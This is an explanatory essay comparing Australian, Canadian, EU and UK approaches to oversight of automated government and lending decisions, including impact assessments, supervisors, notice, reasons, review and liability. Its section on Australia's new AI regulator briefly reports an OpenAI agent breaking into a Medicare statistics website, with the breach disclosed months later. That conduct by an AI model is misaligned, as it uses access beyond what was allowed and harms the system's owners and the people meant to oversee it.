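Under the AHRC's scheme, the agency would first consult. People who made submissions to the AHRC concluded from Robodebt that this should include the staff who run a system as well as the people it affects. Claimants might report that officials had often misjudged people with mental illness. If so, the tool could have learned the same mistake and might breach the right to equality. If the legal test is whether an impairment is "severe", the tool would also be automating a discretionary judgement. Legal authority would be another difficulty. Some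 Australian statutes allow computer programs to make certain decisions, but Farthing and colleagues note doubts about whether those statutes permit fully automated decisions. The agency would probably have to seek new legislation or put an official back into the process.

In Canada, the refusal of a long-term payment would probably count as a high impact, so the tool would be at Level III. The agency could use the tool to recommend a result, but the tool could not refuse anyone on its own. At Level II, the tool could have refused claims automatically, provided the agency gave notice and explained each refusal.

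Under the AI Act proposal, if the agency developed the tool, or commissioned it under its own name, the agency is the provider and assesses it. If the agency bought a finished product, the supplier has already assessed it. In either case the training data would be a problem, since ten years of real decisions are unlikely to be "free of errors". The human oversight requirement would be easier to meet, because a person must be able to intervene but doesn't have to decide each claim. The proposal itself would therefore permit automatic refusals, though the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions would still apply.

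| | AHRC's HRIA | Canada's AIA (2021, Level III) | AI Act proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the check? | The agency | The agency, with an outside expert reviewer | The provider, which may be the agency or its supplier |
| Against what standard? | Human rights law and the three other questions | A scored questionnaire, then the requirements for that level | Legal requirements, largely through technical standards |
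| Whom must they consult? | The public, especially likely claimants | The agency's lawyers and the reviewer | Nobody affected by the tool |
| What do they publish? | Probably the HRIA, through the public register | The AIA results and an account of how the tool works | A database entry with the tool's purpose and instructions |
| What could stop the tool? | A likely breach of human rights, or no legal authority | The deputy head refuses approval | The provider finds a failure, or an authority later orders withdrawal |

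The AHRC's check has the widest scope and is the only one that guarantees claimants are heard before launch. Canada's check sets out most clearly what the agency may do next. It is also the only one that requires a named person to approve the tool, although that person runs the department that wants it. The European check covers how the tool was built in the most detail, which matters here because the fault is probably in the training data.

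The AHRC and the European Commission also proposed "regulatory sandboxes", in which an organisation tests a new system under a regulator's supervision. The AHRC wanted these trials to test effects on human rights, and cited Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which started posting hateful messages within 24 hours of its release. Neither proposal made such trials compulsory.

### Who would supervise?

In Recommendation 22, the AHRC proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office that would advise and train existing regulators rather than replace them. In lending, one of the AHRC's examples, regulators already oversee how banks judge whether a borrower can repay. The commissioner would help those regulators understand a scoring model and where it was likely to go wrong, but they would keep the power to act. The commissioner would also follow trends in AI, advise policy makers and issue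 guidance, including on HRIAs.

Submissions differed on how much power the office should have. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties wanted system audits backed by the power to impose a fine or a ban. The Digital Industry Group, which represents companies such as Google and Facebook, feared that scrutiny of algorithms would expose commercial secrets and deter investment. The AHRC compromised with a commissioner who could investigate or audit a system in some circumstances but could not punish anyone.

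This suits sectors that already have a strong regulator, such as banking. It works less well for the welfare tool, because the Ombudsman can criticise an agency but cannot overrule it, and a tribunal normally hears one person's claim at a time. Under the AHRC's scheme, no regulator would have had the specific task of rejecting a poor HRIA.

Participants also disagreed about whether the commissioner should promote innovation as well as human rights. Some thought one body could do both, while others saw a conflict. The AHRC replied that many companies already have a commercial interest in promoting AI, while far fewer bodies concentrate on rights and safety. A related objection is that an office that talked only about harm would feed public distrust, even of useful systems. The AHRC instead expected people to trust AI more if a strong institution protected them, and expected stable rules to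 attract investment. That is plausible, but the report gives no example of a similar body that has had this effect.

The AI Act proposal gave supervisors much stronger powers. National authorities could demand documents, order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and, for the most serious breaches, impose fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law could also obtain a provider's documentation, which is more than the AHRC sought for itself. But each member state would decide whether its authorities could fine public bodies, so the welfare agency might have faced no fine.

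In Canada the Treasury Board supervised the departments. It could impose consequences under the Financial Administration Act, and it had to approve systems at Level IV. The federal Chief Information Officer could also grant exceptions to the Directive, a power that the 2023 text no longer lists. Keeping supervision inside the government made it quick to set up, but ministers who wanted a system for political reasons would sit in the same cabinet as the Treasury Board's members.

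Britain's Information Commissioner could audit organisations and fine them under data protection law, and the AHRC cited that office as a precedent for the investigative powers of the commissioner it proposed. Britain also had the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised ministers but had no power to compel anyone. Australia's privacy regulator recommended the Centre to the AHRC as "a model that has merit", although the Centre's remit included promoting innovation, a role the AHRC rejected.

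In September 2021 the British government proposed to abolish compulsory data protection impact assessments and to require the Information Commissioner to consider growth and innovation. Britain was considering fewer advance checks while the AHRC and the European Commission were asking for more. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the assessments but required the regulator to consider innovation and competition.

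### Australia's AI Safety Institute and planned regulator

The AI Safety Institute that the Australian government announced in November 2025 has some of the commissioner's advisory functions. It monitors and tests advanced AI and shares what it learns with ministers and regulators. But it belongs to the industry department, whereas the AHRC wanted a statutory office independent of government. The institute concentrates on the capabilities and risks of AI systems, while the commissioner would have focused mainly on human rights, particularly those of vulnerable people.

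In November 2026 the government went further on enforcement than the AHRC had. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator with the power to impose heavy penalties, after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics website in June. According to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026), OpenAI reported the breach three months later in an email to a generic public inbox. Companies will have to report cybersecurity incidents, allow independent assessment of their models and maintain security controls from development onwards. Parliament still has to pass the legislation to create the regulator (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026).

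The AHRC had advised against a dedicated AI regulator because it thought the risks depended on how people used the technology. That reasoning doesn't fit a break-in by an AI agent well, because the danger came from the system's own conduct rather than from a decision about a claimant. The new standards will apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). The developer of a model behind the welfare tool might therefore have to let outsiders test the model, but the announced standards would not require the agency to check how the tool treats claimants.

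## What could a person affected by an AI decision demand?

Someone refused a benefit or a loan may want to know whether an AI system was involved, why they were refused, who can review the decision and who is liable for a mistake. The AHRC's proposals would have given people much stronger rights against government agencies than against companies. The GDPR's main distinction is instead between decisions a machine makes alone and decisions in which a human takes part.

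### Notice

Recommendation 3 would require a federal agency to tell people when it materially used AI in an administrative decision about them, and how they could challenge the decision. Recommendation 10 would require companies to notify people too, but not to tell them how to challenge the decision. Where practical, a company would give notice both before and after deciding.

Some businesses worried about the cost and wanted to know exactly what would trigger the duty to notify. The Digital Industry Group warned that standard wording would only cause "notice fatigue". The AHRC replied that the duty was narrow enough because it applied only to material uses of AI with a legal or similarly significant effect. This reply addresses the number of notices better than their usefulness, especially for companies, whose notices could be one uninformative line.

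Canada's Directive already required notice at all but the lowest impact level. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about significant decisions that are solely automated. The AI Act proposal required notice mainly for chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes, so it would have let a bank score a loan applicant without telling her. For most listed high-risk systems, the adopted Act requires organisations to tell people when the system is used to make or assist decisions about them, but this duty has also been postponed to December 2027.

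Australia will have a weaker duty from 10 December 2026. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, confirms the date in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) and is preparing guidance. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what types of decisions those programs make, according to Gliddon and Pollock's *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* (2026). The duty applies where a program makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one, that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the duty covers decisions made after the start date even if the organisation collected the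 data earlier.

The new duty requires a general disclosure, whereas the AHRC wanted a notice to each person. Someone refused a loan could read in the bank's policy that it uses software for credit decisions, but would not learn whether software had decided their own application or how to challenge the result. The new duty is broader than the AHRC's in one respect, because it depends on the use of a "computer program" and not on whether a simple system like Robodebt counts as AI.

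### Reasons from government agencies

Australian officials have no general common law duty to explain their decisions, but legislation requires reasons for many of them. Written reasons must set out the findings on important facts and refer to the evidence. Recommendation 6 would have confirmed that the right to reasons applies however an agency reaches its decision. On request, the affected person would also receive a technical explanation that an expert could check. Under Recommendation 5, an agency that could produce neither reasons nor a technical explanation should not make the decision.

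The technical explanation was meant to show whether the stated reasons were the real ones, but few people could use it without help. In a consumer law case against the hotel-booking site Trivago, the judge relied on four computer scientists to explain how an algorithm produced its recommendations. Farthing and colleagues mention a suggestion that the government provide neutral experts, but the AHRC did not recommend it.

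The Directive required departments' explanations to be "meaningful". In 2023 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat specified their contents, including the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the main factors behind the decision. The OECD AI Principles call for plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind an outcome so that people can understand and challenge it, but they do not create an enforceable right to that information.

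### Reasons from companies

The AHRC's 2019 discussion paper had raised the possibility of a right to reasons from companies as well. Telstra and others objected that some systems were too complex to explain usefully, and that explanations would be expensive, particularly for small businesses. Explanations might also reveal personal information or trade secrets. Some submissions argued that parliament could instead create a right only for the types of decision that needed one. Supporters of a general right pointed to the imbalance of power between companies and the people they turn down, and suggested limited disclosure where information was sensitive.

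The AHRC acknowledged "genuine commercial and technical obstacles" and did not propose a general right to an explanation. Australian law rarely requires a company to explain any decision, and the AHRC did not think the use of AI should automatically create a new duty. It supported further exceptions in particular fields, guidance on giving reasons, and research into systems that can explain their outputs.

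The AHRC had said that technical difficulty did not excuse government from explaining its decisions. Holding government to a stricter standard is defensible, since a benefit claimant cannot go to a competing welfare agency. But the objections to requiring explanations from private companies are weak for lending. Farthing and colleagues cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as requiring an explanation when someone is refused credit, including where an algorithm was involved. American lenders have been subject to such requirements for decades.

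### Did the AHRC want to ban black box AI?

With black box AI, the people who need to know the reasons for an output cannot find them out. The report's Recommendation 13 is much narrower than the version in its executive summary, which calls for legislation to "prohibit the use of 'black box' or opaque AI" in decisions by non-government bodies. Press accounts repeated the summary's version.

The Commission's report recommended a law for cases where a court, regulator or dispute resolution body already has the power to order a company to produce information. The company would have to comply even if its technology made that difficult. If it failed because of the technology, the body could draw an adverse inference. For example, if a woman sued an employer for sex discrimination and the employer could not comply with an order to show how its software ranked the applicants, the court could treat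 that failure as evidence against the employer.

A company could therefore keep using black box AI, at the risk of losing a case over a decision it could not explain. That risk gives companies a reason to buy systems that keep usable records, but it does not help a person who cannot get a court or regulator to act. The discussion paper had proposed a prohibition, which Microsoft, Telstra and Amazon Web Services opposed, so the summary's wording may come from an earlier draft. The summary also lists a "practical means of appealing" against companies' decisions, but none of the 38 recommendations creates one.

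### The dispute over the GDPR

In 2021 it was unclear whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Its binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. A recital, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding, goes further and mentions "an explanation of the decision reached".

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the articles required only a general account of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, including the right to contest a decision. A European Parliament study from 2020, which Farthing and colleagues cite, found the text inconclusive.

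The EU's highest court largely settled the matter in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The person is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The organisation must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, and must send any claimed trade secrets to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides (MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025)). This procedure resembles the limited disclosure that some submissions to the AHRC had suggested, and it shows that commercial secrecy need not rule out a right to reasons.

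The AI Act proposal gave affected people neither a right to an explanation nor a right to complain. The adopted Act gives them both. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the national authority about a suspected breach. Article 86 lets a person ask the organisation that used a listed high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article also covers decisions in which a human took part. It may have little practical use until the postponed rules on high-risk systems start.

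### Review

Recommendation 8 would have extended merits review by a tribunal to any AI-informed administrative decision that did not already have it, with rare exceptions such as national security. The AHRC also wanted agencies to offer internal review by a human. The Commonwealth Bank and others opposed such changes, and some critics noted that human intervention can introduce errors as well as correct them.

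A person can also ask a court to rule whether a decision was lawful, but automation has made the availability of this review less certain. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 case, a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter about his tax debt. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a reviewable "decision", because a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion". Justice Kerr disagreed, arguing that the legal concept had to keep up with how agencies actually make decisions. The AHRC proposed to clarify the word "decision" in the law on giving reasons for decisions, but said only that reform of judicial review might be necessary in future.

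Canada's Directive required a human to make the final decision in high-risk cases. Farthing and colleagues overstate the Directive when they describe Canada as requiring human review of high-risk automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments only to tell people about existing options for recourse.

Article 22 of the GDPR lets an organisation fully automate a significant decision only if it is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it or the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The reviewer usually works for the same organisation, so this review is weaker than one by an independent tribunal. But it covers decisions by companies, for which the AHRC proposed no right of review.

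In September 2021 the British government asked whether to remove Article 22 from its version of the GDPR, as a taskforce had recommended. The government argued in its consultation paper that the article's limits were unclear and that human review might become impractical as automation spread. For example, the health service had used a tool to identify about 1.5 million people for priority COVID-19 vaccination, and had to work out whether family doctors were involved enough for Article 22 not to apply. Companies could also avoid the article by adding a token human to the process. These are better arguments for redrafting the right than for abolishing it.

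ITPro reported in *UK gov urged to protect human right to review AI decisions* that BCS, the professional body for IT, had asked ministers to keep the right to human review of AI decisions, including those about loans. The UK government dropped the idea of removing this right in June 2022, after the vast majority of respondents opposed it.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the article instead. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". People can still obtain human intervention and contest a decision. Ramsay's *UK data reform becomes reality* notes that stricter limits remain for special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Section 80 of the Act, *Automated decision-making*, treats a decision as solely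 automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so adding a token human does not change how the decision is classified.

### Liability

Several companies may contribute to one AI decision, and each can blame another. Recommendation 11 would have created a rebuttable presumption that the organisation responsible for a decision is legally liable for it, however it was made. A bank could try to recover its losses from a software supplier, but the customer would not have to work out which of them had caused the error. Microsoft and others thought existing law was enough. The AHRC agreed that existing law would settle most cases, but wanted the presumption for the unclear ones.

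Under the presumption, an affected person knows whom to sue but gains no new grounds for suing. A bank is liable for discriminating against a borrower, but usually not for misjudging the borrower's prospects, because it has no duty to lend.

None of the overseas texts had an equivalent. The AI Act proposal provided for fines, which do not compensate anyone, and the Directive provided for measures within government. The GDPR does allow people to claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

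### An example: a bank refuses a loan

Suppose a woman applies for a personal loan and the bank's system refuses it with no employee involved. The system has wrongly matched her with someone of the same name who did not pay a phone bill. The table shows her main entitlements in 2021.

| Where she applies | Must the bank tell her that the decision was automated? | Must it give reasons? | Can she make a human reconsider? |
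|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, existing law | No | No, but it must give some written information if it relied on her credit record | No general right |
| Sydney, under the AHRC's proposals | Yes | No new right | No new right |
| Paris | Yes | It must explain the logic involved, in disputed detail | Yes |
| Toronto | No general duty | No general duty | No general right |
| London | Yes | As in Paris | Yes, though the government was considering removing this right |

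In Sydney, the written information might lead her to check her credit record and find the phone bill. She would learn from the AHRC's notice that software was involved, but not what it had got wrong. In Paris or London, she could describe the mix-up to an employee who had to consider her explanation.

The Directive would not help her in Toronto, because it covers federal departments, not private banks. She could use Canada's private-sector privacy law to ask for the information the bank held about her. A federal bill introduced in 2020 would have entitled her to an explanation of the automated decision, but it lapsed in 2021, and its successor lapsed in January 2025.

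If an employee looks at the score and clicks "refuse", the AHRC's notice would still be due, because AI remains a material factor. In Paris and London, the bank could argue that Article 22 no longer applied, but the argument's success would depend on whether the employee had really considered the case. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in 2023 by holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

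The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, also gives a borrower in Paris a more specific right to request an explanation and human review when a lender's assessment involves automated processing. In London, the bank may automate the refusal, subject to the safeguards in the 2025 Act. In Sydney, the main change will be the new paragraph in the bank's privacy policy.

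### Which entitlements would have helped with Robodebt?

Robodebt's central error was to take a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly across the year when it lacked details of their earnings. For example, a student might earn $13,000 in six months, then lose her job, claim a benefit and truthfully report no income. The system would divide the $13,000 by 26, treat her as having earned $500 in each fortnight she was on the benefit, and calculate a debt.

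Telling her that a computer had produced the debt would not have shown her the mistake. Information on how to challenge the debt, which Recommendation 3 also required, would have been more useful. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman urged the department to make its letters clearer so that people could respond properly.

Reasons would have helped recipients most at the start. A letter saying "we divided your annual income by 26" would have let many of them see what was wrong. The agency could easily have explained the system, because it used an averaging rule rather than black box AI. A right to human intervention like the one in Article 22 would have helped less, because an official applying the same rule would have reached the same figure.

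The presumption of liability would have added little, since the government was already known to be responsible. Merits review already existed, and it worked for some of the people who used it. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts based on averaging. An appeal would have tested the method in public, but the department did not appeal and kept using the method for other people until late 2019. One submission to the AHRC had argued that agencies should use the results of reviews to improve their systems, but Recommendation 8 did not require this.
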